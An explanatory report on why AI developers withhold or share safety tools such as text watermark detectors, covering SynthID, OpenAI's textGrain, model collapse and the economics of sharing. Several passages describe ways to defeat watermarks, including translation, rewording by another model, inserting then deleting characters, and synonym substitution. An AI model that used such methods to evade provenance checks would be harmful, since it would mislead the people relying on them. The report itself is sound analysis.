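# Why AI developers withhold safety tools that double as competitive assets

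## What makes a safety tool a competitive asset?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, can recognise text that Claude produced because Claude's word choices carry a faint statistical pattern and Anthropic has the secret key needed to detect it. A teacher with access to this detector could check whether Claude wrote an essay. Anthropic could also use it to find Claude's old output on the web and exclude that text from its next model's training data.

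Anthropic's detector uses a secret detection key to find a pattern, called a watermark, in Claude's output. It is an example of a safety tool, meaning software, data or a method that detects, measures or reduces harm from AI systems. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, regulators, news media, educational organisations and several other kinds of body can apply to use the detector, but the general public cannot. Anthropic gives compliance with European law as its reason for watermarking and does not mention using the detector on training data. That use is technically possible, though, for Anthropic and for any other developer that can recognise its own output.

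A developer withholds a working safety tool when it gives outsiders neither the tool nor its results. Hoarding means withholding for commercial gain. Outsiders can usually see that a company is withholding a tool, but they have to infer why, and some possible reasons have nothing to do with money. For example, a developer might withhold a detector of AI-written text because its mistakes could get an innocent student into trouble.

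### Four kinds of private value

A safety tool can bring its owner better training data, a better or more trusted product, knowledge about rivals, and easier compliance with rules.

A watermark that helps people trust what they read can also help a developer protect the quality of its training data. Much of the text that developers train on comes from web pages, and a growing part of it is synthetic data, meaning text, images or other data that an AI model produced. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety, an effect known as model collapse. *BitMark* (2025) proposes a watermark for AI-made images as a remedy. A developer marks every image that its model makes and later drops the marked images from new training sets. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes how watermarks on text can likewise support both readers' trust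 now and the quality of training data later.

A safety tool's value to a product is clearest where detection itself is sold. Substack, a newsletter platform, has built in an AI-text detector from the specialist company Pangram, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported. This gives Pangram a customer and Substack a feature that may reassure its readers. The public seems to want such tools. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But a detector can also put off paying users who don't want their text recognised, and TechSpot named lost sales as a possible reason why OpenAI had not released the text detector it had built.

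Less obviously, a safety tool can help a developer learn about its rivals. Researchers have found that some watermarks carry over from one model to another, a property *BitMark* calls "radioactivity". If a competitor trains a model on another company's marked output, traces of the mark may appear in the new model's output, and the holder of the detection key could then tell where the competitor got its data. Safety testing can also expose rivals' weaknesses. When a prompt defeats one model's safeguards, every developer can treat it as a warning, but they can also learn from it where a competitor's product is weak.

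A developer with a working watermark and detector can meet a condition of selling in Europe. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to mark AI output so that its origin can be detected and verified (DLA Piper, 2026). Providers had until 2 December to bring older models into line, according to Axios. The accompanying code of practice, which around 190 organisations had signed by August, also obliges companies that watermark their output to offer a way of checking the marks, Search Engine Journal reports. A developer with these tools can also help its business customers comply. Anthropic, for example, lets selected enterprises use its detector if they have to check marks on their own Claude output.

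A tool's exclusivity value is the part of its value that disappears when rivals can use it too. For compliance, this part is very small, because Google's models are no less compliant when a competitor adopts Google's technique, as competitors have done. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) identifies the Claude watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how OpenAI puts Google's SynthID watermark into images under a partnership with Google. Exclusivity value is larger for better training data and knowledge about rivals, because the benefit is a lead over competitors, which shrinks once they have the same tool. Product value lies in between. Readers may trust a platform more for having a detector even if every platform has one, but the detector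 no longer gives them a reason to choose that platform.

### Degrees of sharing

An owner usually has more options than secrecy or full release. It can publish a result, share signals, answer queries, lend the tool to approved outsiders, release the code, or explain the method, and it gives up something different with each.

Publishing a tool's results gives away the least competitive advantage. In May 2024 OpenAI had a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, for detecting images made by its DALL·E 3 model. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that it correctly identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images, wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images, and also flagged 5–10% of images from other AI models. Only approved testers could run it. Competitors can learn from such figures what accuracy is achievable, and evaders may get a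 hint about weak spots, but neither group gains access to the tool.

A signal is a single finding that others can act on, such as a prompt that breaks through a model's safeguards. Six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange signals through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A company that shares a signal gives up its head start and may reveal a weakness of its own. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage. The members' agreement allows recipients to use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which suggests that the information also has commercial uses.

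An owner that answers queries runs the tool itself and returns only the verdict. OpenAI does this for images and audio. Anyone can upload a file to its public verification page, and since July 2026 organisations have been able to build the check into their own software. OpenAI keeps the code and any keys but gives up some control over who submits files and why. Someone trying to evade detection can keep altering and resubmitting a file until the tool no longer detects the mark. A competitor could in principle run a whole training set through the service, unless the owner limits the number of queries or forbids that use in its terms.

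Vetted access lets approved outsiders use a tool without the company publishing it. OpenAI chose this route for the text detector it announced in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that researchers and expert organisations can apply, that OpenAI decides case by case, and that the tool shows only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives, and *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes text detection as an early technology with significant limitations. The owner can withdraw access at any time, but it is no longer the only one who can evaluate the tool, and independent testers may find errors that it missed or preferred not to discuss.

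A company that releases code or weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can run it, change it and build it into a competing product. Google has nevertheless released code for its text watermark, in a version that works with software from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, InfoQ (2026) reported. OpenAI plans an open-source release of its own text watermark, according to Rijo. In both cases, an outsider without the detection key could not use the released program to recognise the company's own text. Although Google's text watermarking code is open to all, its SynthID Detector for images, video and audio is still in testing with journalists and media professionals, Search Engine Journal notes.

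Explaining how a tool works lets others build their own. On 2 December 2026 the French developer Mistral published a long account of its watermark, Keyrings, and the matching detector, TextOrca. *Keyrings and TextOrca* illustrates the principle with coin tosses. Suppose a computer generates heads and tails from a formula and a secret starting number. The sequence looks like the tosses of a fair coin to everyone else, but whoever knows the number can regenerate the sequence and compare. A fair coin would match a given run of 12 tosses with a probability of 2⁻¹², or about once in 4,000 tries. A watermark ties a model's word choices to a secret key in much the same way, so Mistral could describe everything except the key and remain the only one able to recognise its models' text.

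Mistral gave up know-how, and its own article shows how quickly competitors can use such know-how. Mistral reports that the new method detected 91–95% of marked passages of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a target of one false alarm per thousand texts. It outperformed comparable versions of Google's SynthID-Text and of textGrain, the watermark OpenAI had announced two months earlier.

The six forms of sharing differ in both how much they provide and how many people receive it, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. A public query page gives very little to very many people, while vetted access may give a great deal to a few. Asking whether a developer "shares its detector" is therefore not very useful without specifying what it shares and with whom.

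### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people. A public good is one that many people can use at once and that nobody can keep others from using. Mistral's published method is a public good, since a thousand developers can read it as easily as one. Many people can also use a club good at once, but its supplier can exclude those who have not paid or qualified. A detector available only by application is a club good, and it becomes close to a public good once its owner publishes both the code and the key.

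Safety tools that people try to evade are imperfect public goods because wide use can make them less effective, which does not happen to a textbook public good such as a lighthouse. Each additional user of a detector might leak it or be an evader in disguise, and a detector that evaders have learned to beat is less useful to everyone.

Free riding means using what others contribute without contributing. Suppose one developer spends heavily on a detector and releases it, and four competitors use it to clean their own training data. All five benefit, but only one has paid. Each of them does better by waiting for another to go first, and if they all wait, there is no detector. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, described the same problem among companies that suffer cyberattacks in its June 2015 report *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*.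 Competitors can take advantage of what a company shares and give nothing back, which may discourage companies from sharing at all.

### Cheap to copy, costly to share

A detection key is essentially a secret number that costs nothing to send, but sharing it can put its owner at a disadvantage. A competitor with the key can find the owner's synthetic text in its own training data and remove it, without having paid for the research. If the key leaks further, evaders can test in private whether their edits have erased the watermark, and forgers can produce text that the detector wrongly attributes to the owner's model.

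The Congressional Research Service estimated that sharing information about cyberattacks, including the fee for joining a specialised organisation, would probably cost a company less than $100,000. It compared this with an average of $12.7 million for a cybercrime incident in fiscal year 2014, a figure from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Companies still held back, in part because sharing with a competitor can give away lessons "that were learned at great expense". A company that has developed a defence must decide whether to keep it as an advantage, sell it or give it away, and the trivial cost of copying it has little effect on that decision.

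The Congressional Research Service observed that companies with similar products and technology have the most to learn from one another but are also the most likely to be competitors. AI developers fit this pattern closely. They train on many of the same web pages, so the same detectors are useful to them, and they sell to the same customers.

### Why cybersecurity is a useful comparison

Security companies have faced this conflict for decades. They rely on threat data, which is information that helps to recognise an attack, such as a malicious web address or a sample of malware (harmful software). When some antivirus programs find malware on a customer's computer, they automatically report it to the vendor, which can then update the protection of all its customers. If the vendor shared the sample, other vendors could protect their customers too. But better threat data is a reason to buy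 one vendor's product over another's, so a vendor that shares its data gives away part of what it sells. The Frontier Model Forum points AI developers to cybersecurity as a field where the exchange of such information is more mature.

The comparison fits some AI safety tools better than others. Signals about AI misuse are much like malicious addresses, in that a company can share one and keep the rest of a large collection to itself. But a detection key is a single secret, and anyone who has both the key and the published method has the whole tool.

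Much of the threat data that companies exchange in the United States passes through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), membership bodies that usually serve one sector each. They began with a 1998 presidential directive on protecting critical infrastructure. Membership is voluntary, and in 2015 the financial services ISAC offered tiers from free, with limited benefits, to $49,950 a year. An ISAC is thus a club in the economist's sense, but the fee excludes only those who do not pay. According to the Congressional Research Service, there was usually no mechanism to stop a member from receiving information while contributing none. The food industry's ISAC shut down because its members shared too little.

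## What does a synthetic-data detector give its owner?

A synthetic-data detector estimates whether an AI model produced a piece of content. Some detectors are trained classifiers, which pick up habits of style that many AI models share. Anyone with enough examples can build one. Other detectors use a detection key to read a watermark. AI developers have only a partial view of synthetic text, much as a security company mainly sees the attacks on its own customers.

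### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer collects texts by people and by AI models, labels each one, and trains a small language model to predict the labels. The trained model gives any new text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score above which a text counts as synthetic. Anthropic mentions two signs of AI text, frequent use of the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y".

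Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained several classifiers on a public collection of texts by people and 27 AI models in ten subject areas. The classifier they went on to use correctly classified about 95% of unseen texts from that collection. Its accuracy fell to 86% on a harder set, which covered four new subject areas and included text by GPT-4, whose output was not in the training data.

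A classifier can recognise text from any developer's models, including developers that don't watermark or cooperate. But its owner has to keep retraining it, because it depends on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve. Classifiers also often do worse on unfamiliar material and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers, according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

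### Watermarks and the green list

A language model writes in tokens. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to hide a pattern in these draws:

1. A program takes the token that the model has just written and turns it into a number with a secret formula.
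2. It uses the number to start a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green list" and the rest on a "red list".
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.
4. The model draws the next token, and the program starts again with a new list.

Someone who knows the secret formula can rebuild every list from the text alone, without running the model, and count the green tokens. A person who knows nothing of the lists will hit a green token about as often as chance predicts. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

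z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The z-score measures how far the count of green tokens lies above the expected number, in standard deviations. Suppose a text of 200 tokens has 130 green ones, and each green list holds half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5). Unmarked text would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000. When they watermarked 200-token passages from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of them.

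The method works less well on predictable text. A model will nearly always write "Obama" after "Barack", whatever the lists contain, and computer code leaves it similarly little choice. Many of the passages the test missed were near-copies of human writing that the model had memorised. Missing these is fairly harmless for someone cleaning training data, since they are close to human text anyway.

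False alarms also matter less in data cleaning than in a school. At a false-alarm rate of three per 100,000, a developer that checked a billion human documents would wrongly discard about 30,000 of them and hardly notice the loss.

### How SynthID-Text differs

SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini chatbot and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, chooses each token through a knockout tournament without changing the model's scores. The program combines the detection key with the last four tokens to make a seed, which gives every token in the vocabulary a secret value of 0 or 1 for each round. The model then draws the candidates using its ordinary probabilities, so the same token may appear more than once. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. In each round, the candidates are paired at random and the one with the higher value advances, with ties settled at random, until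 one is left. To check a text, the detector recomputes the secret values of its tokens and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

Suppose a model would choose "grey" 90% of the time and "overcast" 10% of the time, and the tournament has a single round with two candidates. In 82% of cases both candidates are the same word, so the secret values don't affect the result. In the other 18% they differ, and each word wins half the time, averaged over many seeds. "Grey" therefore still appears 81% + 9% = 90% of the time. A green list with δ = 2 would reduce this to about 83% on average, because an unlikely word's probability rises more when it is on the green list than it falls when it is on the red one.

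In this example, the average secret value of the chosen words rises from 0.5 to 0.545. If the two words were equally likely, it would rise to 0.625. As with the green list, the mark is stronger when the model has more real choices.

Google DeepMind compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark to test whether users noticed a difference. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance. In a separate test on a smaller model, watermarking slowed text generation by 0.57%. Developers therefore have little reason to reject a watermark over answer quality or speed.

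A key can detect only text that a model marked with that key. Anthropic's key cannot show whether a competitor's model wrote a passage, and Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, concluded that finding all watermarked text would require developers to coordinate. Outsiders cannot easily detect a watermark without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran statistical tests on the output of a Claude model that Anthropic describes as watermarked and could not determine whether it contained a watermark.

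### How much one key can clean

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 documents from the web for training. People wrote 700 of them, and the models of three developers wrote 100 each. Each developer has a detector that catches 99% of its own models' text and never flags human text. The last two rows of the table add a public classifier that catches 90% of all synthetic text but wrongly flags 10% of human text.

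| Detector used | Synthetic documents left | Human documents left | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The developer's own | 201 | 700 | 22% |
| Two developers' | 102 | 700 | 13% |
| All three developers' | 3 | 700 | 0.4% |
| Public classifier | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |
| Public classifier and the developer's own | 20 | 630 | 3.1% |

A developer that uses only its own detector removes 99 documents, which leaves 201 synthetic documents among the remaining 901. If the three developers pool their detectors, each is left with 3 synthetic documents among 703.

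The public classifier outperforms any single key, although the developer loses 70 human documents by using it. If the two tools make unrelated mistakes, adding its own key to the classifier lowers the developer's synthetic share only from 4.5% to 3.1%. Exclusive access to a key is therefore worth less when everyone can get a good classifier, such as the one Drayson and colleagues have published for anyone to download.

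None of the three developers has an advantage over the other two either, since each can remove a third of the synthetic text. But a developer whose models were much more popular would have one. If its models had written 200 of the 300 synthetic documents, it could reduce the synthetic share to 13% with its own key, while a newcomer whose model had written ten would still be at 29%.

Estimates of how much online content is synthetic vary widely. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites research that found up to 40% of content on popular sites such as Quora was AI-generated. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) gives a projection of up to 74% for newly indexed web pages, but this includes pages that people wrote and AI modified.

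A detection rate of 99% is optimistic for text found on the web. People edit and shorten model output, and those who run an openly released model on their own computers can leave out the watermark. Text generated before a developer began watermarking has no mark. Claude's watermark dates from 2026, so no key can detect most of what Claude wrote in the three years before that.

### Does filtering improve a model?

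Filtering is worth paying for only if synthetic text makes the next model worse. The best-known evidence that it can comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations.

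The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. Later generations, trained without any of the original text, did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

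Models collapse this way partly because rare things drop out of samples. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with hats in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*. If 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue, a random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance of containing no red hats. A model trained on that sample writes only about blue hats, its text makes red hats rarer on the web, and the next sample is even less likely to include one.

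In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They found that models did not collapse when synthetic text accumulated alongside the real text instead of replacing it. Vu and colleagues also call full replacement impractical, and they use published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models to show that developers reuse earlier data and add to it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes, however, that even without collapse, a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone.

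The damage from training on synthetic text also depends on how the model picks its words. Shumailov's team used beam search, which looks for the most probable passage. Drayson and colleagues repeated the experiment on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, using different methods of picking words. After nine generations of purely synthetic training, perplexity rose from 13 to 89 with beam search, but only to 15 when the model drew words at random from its full probability distribution. Developers rarely use beam search for open-ended writing, so the 2024 result from Shumailov's team probably overstates the danger from ordinary chatbot text.

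Drayson and colleagues then tested a detector as a remedy, which makes theirs the most relevant experiment here. They used it to estimate how likely each document in an unlabeled mixture of human and synthetic text was to be synthetic. They then drew a new training set at random from the mixture. They kept the suspect documents in the mixture but made them less likely to be selected, and any document could appear up to ten times. They repeated this over nine generations with SmolLM2 and with GPT-2, an older model of 117 million parameters, and compared the results with training on the whole mixture.

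The detector lowered the final model's perplexity in all 12 comparisons, by between 1.5% and 7.4% in 11 of them. In the twelfth the reduction was 26%, but that test used GPT-2 with a method of picking words that the researchers chose because it caused especially bad collapse. When the mixture was half human and half synthetic, the resampled data also gave better results than a perfect filter that removed every synthetic document. Some of that gain may come from the resampled sets being larger than the human-only set. Still, it suggests that deleting all synthetic text isn't the best policy, and that a detector is valuable partly because it helps its owner choose which synthetic text to keep.

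Both models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers only trained existing models further, whereas developers also filter data for training models from scratch. Drayson and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that collapse is worse in larger models. If so, a detector would be worth more to a large developer than these percentages imply.

Research published in 2026 has moved from studying single models to studying many models that share the web. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* treats synthetic text like an infection that passes back and forth between models and datasets. Vu and colleagues studied developers that each have some private data, publish their models' output, and train on everybody's output. In their mathematical analysis and in experiments with language models, the models grew more alike on shared tasks but also learned concepts from one another that their own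 data lacked.

A developer's next model can learn little from the developer's own old output, but it may learn something new from a rival's. The text that a developer can remove with its own key may therefore be the text it most wants to remove, and the drop from 22% to 0.4% in the table above may overstate how much pooling keys helps the model.

### Do owners of data from before 2022 have a lasting advantage?

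Developers can avoid synthetic text without a detector by using documents older than the chatbots. Shumailov and colleagues saw a "first mover advantage" for developers that collected their data early, and Burden and colleagues have developed the idea into an argument about competition. A collection of web data made before generative AI became widely available in 2022 is almost certainly clean, and nobody can now make another. Burden and colleagues compare such data to low-background steel, made before the first nuclear explosions of 1945, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments need because later steel is slightly radioactive. They think companies that run email, messaging or photo storage services are especially well placed because they have large amounts of old material that was never public.

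The argument is weaker for public web pages than for private data. Vu and colleagues show that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has supplied training data for the GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models. A newcomer can still download its older collections. Burden and colleagues warn that the date on a web page is easy to change, but an archive has its own record of when it copied the page. Old emails and messages are exclusive to the companies that hold them, though privacy law and users' objections may limit how those companies can use them.

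A model trained only on text from before 2022 would have no information about later events, software or research, so developers have kept collecting new text. Meta said the training data for Llama 3 ran to the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

Developers make synthetic text on purpose, which is the strongest evidence that it isn't simply contamination. Microsoft trained an early version of Phi on artificial "textbook" material along with code and questions from programmers' websites. It kept using synthetic text in later versions, and used it during fine-tuning to fill gaps in Phi's mathematical reasoning.

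Text that a developer orders for a purpose and can check is different from unlabelled text in a web crawl. Phi's record therefore shows that a developer without a private store of old human writing can make some of what it needs, but not that unfiltered synthetic text is harmless. A good detector would also make old data less of an advantage, by letting newcomers pick out human writing from the present-day web. Burden and colleagues assume that current methods for doing this work poorly. That was a fair description of classifiers, but it is less accurate for watermarked text.

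A large user base may be a longer-lasting advantage than an old archive. Millions of people write to chatbots every day and rate the answers, and Shumailov and colleagues expect such records of human interaction to become more valuable as synthetic text spreads. A newcomer with few users would collect little of this material even if it had a detector.

### Trust, moderation and detection as a service

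Detectors can also bring in customers directly. MagicShot's *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* describes how Google has built checks for its SynthID watermark into its search engine and browser, so people don't need to visit a separate page to use them. Google also offers its business cloud customers a tool for detecting AI content, partly to help them moderate what users post. A social network struggling with automated spam might choose Google's cloud over a competitor's to get such a tool, and Google could use the same technology on its own platforms.

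After Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark, a writer at Android Authority hoped that Gemini would soon adopt text watermarking too, although Gemini had been watermarking its text since 2024. This is only one article, but it suggests that Google had gained little public trust from a watermark that readers could neither see nor test.

Selling detection is harder for a developer with a watermark key than for a specialist such as Pangram. A teacher or an editor wants to know whether any AI model wrote a text, and a key can answer only for one company's models. Srinivasan describes a costly process of trying one detector after another without ever being sure, since the right one may be missing. However, watermark tests can have a false-alarm rate much lower than 1%, which he considers too high for many uses in education and spam filtering. A service that read every large developer's watermark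 would be worth more to customers than the same detectors sold separately, so an owner could gain from its rivals joining in, unlike in training data.

A watermark may put off even some customers who write their own text. Axios pointed out that press officers who use Claude to tidy up, translate or format their own drafts could end up publishing text that carries an AI mark. Anthropic says that this is unlikely with light proofreading, which leaves nearly all of the writer's words in place, but that a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

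### How large is the advantage?

No developer has published how much it gains by removing its own synthetic text from its training data. The nearest evidence comes from Drayson and colleagues, who measured improvements of 1.5% to 7.4% in most of their comparisons. They used very small models and compared a detector with no detector. A competitor without the key would still have classifiers, old web archives and ordinary filters for low-quality text, so keeping the key secret probably gives a smaller gain. That gain is likely to be modest for most developers, though perhaps still worth having for a company that spends heavily on each new model.

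The advantage could grow if AI writing becomes so close to human writing that classifiers stop working. Developers would then need keys to recognise synthetic text reliably, and the company with the most widely used model would have the most useful key. The commercial value of detection services is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whether customers can check text against all the major models at once.

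## What have AI developers withheld, and what have they released?

By about the summer of 2023, OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text and a detector that could read it. It left the watermark off, and it did not let outsiders check text for an OpenAI watermark until October 2026. The public knows more about this case than most because the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in August 2024.

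### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI released its first tool for detecting AI text, a classifier, in January 2023. By the company's own account, it could confidently identify only 26% of AI-written text. OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

The watermark was a separate project and apparently worked much better. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* repeats the Journal's figure of 99.9% effectiveness, which came from the internal documents. Slashdot's *OpenAI Grapples With Unreleased AI Detection Tool Amid Cheating Concerns* adds that the figure applied to substantial amounts of AI text. Staff had debated the project for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about one, according to the Journal excerpt reprinted by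 the news site OODA Loop. One insider told the Journal that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI had also found that the watermark did not make ChatGPT's writing worse, according to BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024).

OpenAI commissioned or ran two surveys in April 2023. Respondents to the worldwide survey supported a detection tool by four to one, but ChatGPT users were warier. According to the Journal's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 69% of those users thought cheating detection would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added watermarks and a competitor did not. BGR at one point says this last group would stop using ChatGPT, which overstates their answer. Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people later do. Still, the results worried the company, and OODA Loop's excerpt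 describes employees as torn between being transparent and attracting and keeping users.

By the users' answers, OpenAI stood to lose customers if it watermarked alone, but far fewer if its rivals did too. OpenAI would therefore have gained if Google and Anthropic had also adopted a watermark, and giving them the technology might even have helped. This differs from exclusivity value, where an owner loses because rivals get its tool. Willison similarly concluded from the survey that a company that adds a watermark puts itself at a disadvantage and stops few cheats, because a determined cheat can pick another good chatbot that has none.

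OpenAI gave other reasons in public. On the day of the Journal's story, it updated its May 2024 post on content provenance to confirm that the method existed. OpenAI called the method highly accurate, even against local changes such as paraphrasing, but said that people could defeat it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between each word and the next and then deleting those characters. Deleting the characters works because many watermarks tie each word to the text before it, which the deletion changes.

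OpenAI's second worry was about people who write in English as a foreign language. A watermark detector could correctly identify text as ChatGPT's and still do harm if a student who had used ChatGPT to polish clumsy English was then suspected of cheating. Gizmodo links this worry to the bias of other AI detectors, which is a somewhat different concern.

OpenAI also pointed out that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them when people check a lot of text. At one false alarm per thousand, for instance, schools that checked a million honest essays would wrongly flag a thousand. OpenAI was also studying signed metadata, a label attached to a file with a cryptographic signature, which would produce no false alarms. It had prioritized sound and images over text because it considered them riskier at the time.

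These concerns are reasonable, but not all of them support withholding the detector completely. A detector that misses translated essays can still catch students who paste ChatGPT's answer unchanged. BGR reports that OpenAI staff had discussed giving the tool only to educators, or to companies that help schools identify AI writing, because wide access would help bad actors work out the technique. Restricting access would have dealt with part of the evasion problem but done little for the student with polished English.

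### The watermark in late 2026

OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026, in response to the EU's AI Act. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, were to mark eligible users' text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who use the models through OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default. Rijo reports that OpenAI said it was not making the watermark a worldwide default at launch, and that starting with one region would give it "room to learn".

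The published test results are well below 99.9%. At a target of one false alarm per hundred, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. For 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (roughly, "AI's words start to carry a secret code"), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, told the newspaper that a watermark can be a clue to where a text came from but cannot show how much of it a person wrote.

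OpenAI's 2023 watermark and textGrain may be different methods, and OpenAI published no test results for the 2023 watermark, so nobody outside the company can compare them properly. But the new figures support OpenAI's claim that evasion was a real problem. They also suggest that the 99.9% figure applied to long, unedited passages. If so, the tool would have worked less well for many teachers than the Journal's readers would have expected.

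OpenAI's *Content Provenance API* page offers the company's text detector to academic and research organisations that study provenance, the reliability of detection, or how people interpret the results. The programme excludes commercial use and "academic integrity", so teachers still can't use the detector to check essays, though a university may apply to study it. Organisations that have an OpenAI account director can ask them about other uses.

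The situation that the 2023 survey described has since reversed. Anthropic says it watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text carries no watermark by default, so an American who dislikes watermarks has a reason to prefer ChatGPT to Claude. The magazine Information Age found some reports of people cancelling their Claude subscriptions over the plan, including a software engineer who asked why someone outside the EU should have to watermark paid work. These anecdotes show that the users in OpenAI's survey weren't all bluffing, but not how many customers Anthropic lost.

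OpenAI turned on a text watermark, at least in Europe, only when a law that applied to all the large developers required it. The technical objections remained, and the company still keeps the detector off the public web because of its errors. But the law had stopped companies from winning customers in the EU by promising unmarked text. This fits the survey explanation better than OpenAI's stated reasons, although the law would have forced OpenAI to act whatever its motives were.

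### Google's SynthID

Google, by contrast, announced in May 2024 that text from its Gemini app would carry a SynthID watermark, and in October it released the code and published a paper that described the method and a test on real users, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. The Decoder, a news site about AI, says developers could get the code from the software site GitHub, Google's toolkit for responsible AI, and Hugging Face.

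Google released the SynthID-Text calculation but kept the keys needed to recognise Gemini's text. Opace, a British web agency, noted on 30 October 2026 that Google's public checker accepted images, video and audio but not text. Opace has also built a web page that runs the published calculation on any text a visitor pastes in, using three demonstration keys. A passage marked with one of these keys scores high under that key and shows no signal under the other two. None of the three can detect text from Gemini.

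Google looks more open than OpenAI was in 2024, but neither company gave teachers a way to check whether a student's text came from its model. The lack of a public text detector may explain why Google could start watermarking without upsetting its users. OpenAI's staff were debating a tool to catch cheating, whereas Google's users can be caught only if Google itself checks for the watermark.

Google's published method for marking text, SynthID-Text, has spread widely. Anthropic says it adopted a version in August 2026, which also marks text when customers use supported Claude models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI reports that it added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, but it developed its own method for text. Mistral also built its own, and could use SynthID-Text as a benchmark because Google had published it.

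But sharing a method doesn't let companies detect text from each other's models, since each company has its own key. T. J. Thomson, a media researcher at RMIT University in Australia, told Information Age that checking where a text came from will remain "piecemeal and fraught" until tools work across companies.

### Was training data a motive?

A company might keep a detector to itself so that rivals can't use it to clean their training data. This motive does not appear in OpenAI's public statements or in the accounts of the Journal's documents by Gizmodo, BGR and Willison. Anthropic cites only the law as its reason. In Google's case, too, the motive is a guess that no documents support.

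Training data was probably not OpenAI's main reason for withholding its watermark detector. OpenAI had left the watermark off, so it could not have used the detector to filter ChatGPT's output from a web crawl in 2024. A developer that cared mostly about training data would have switched the watermark on, said little about it and kept the key secret.

Google comes closer to that pattern. It has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and only Google can detect the watermark. But Google would also keep detection to itself if it only wanted to protect the watermark from forgery and evasion.

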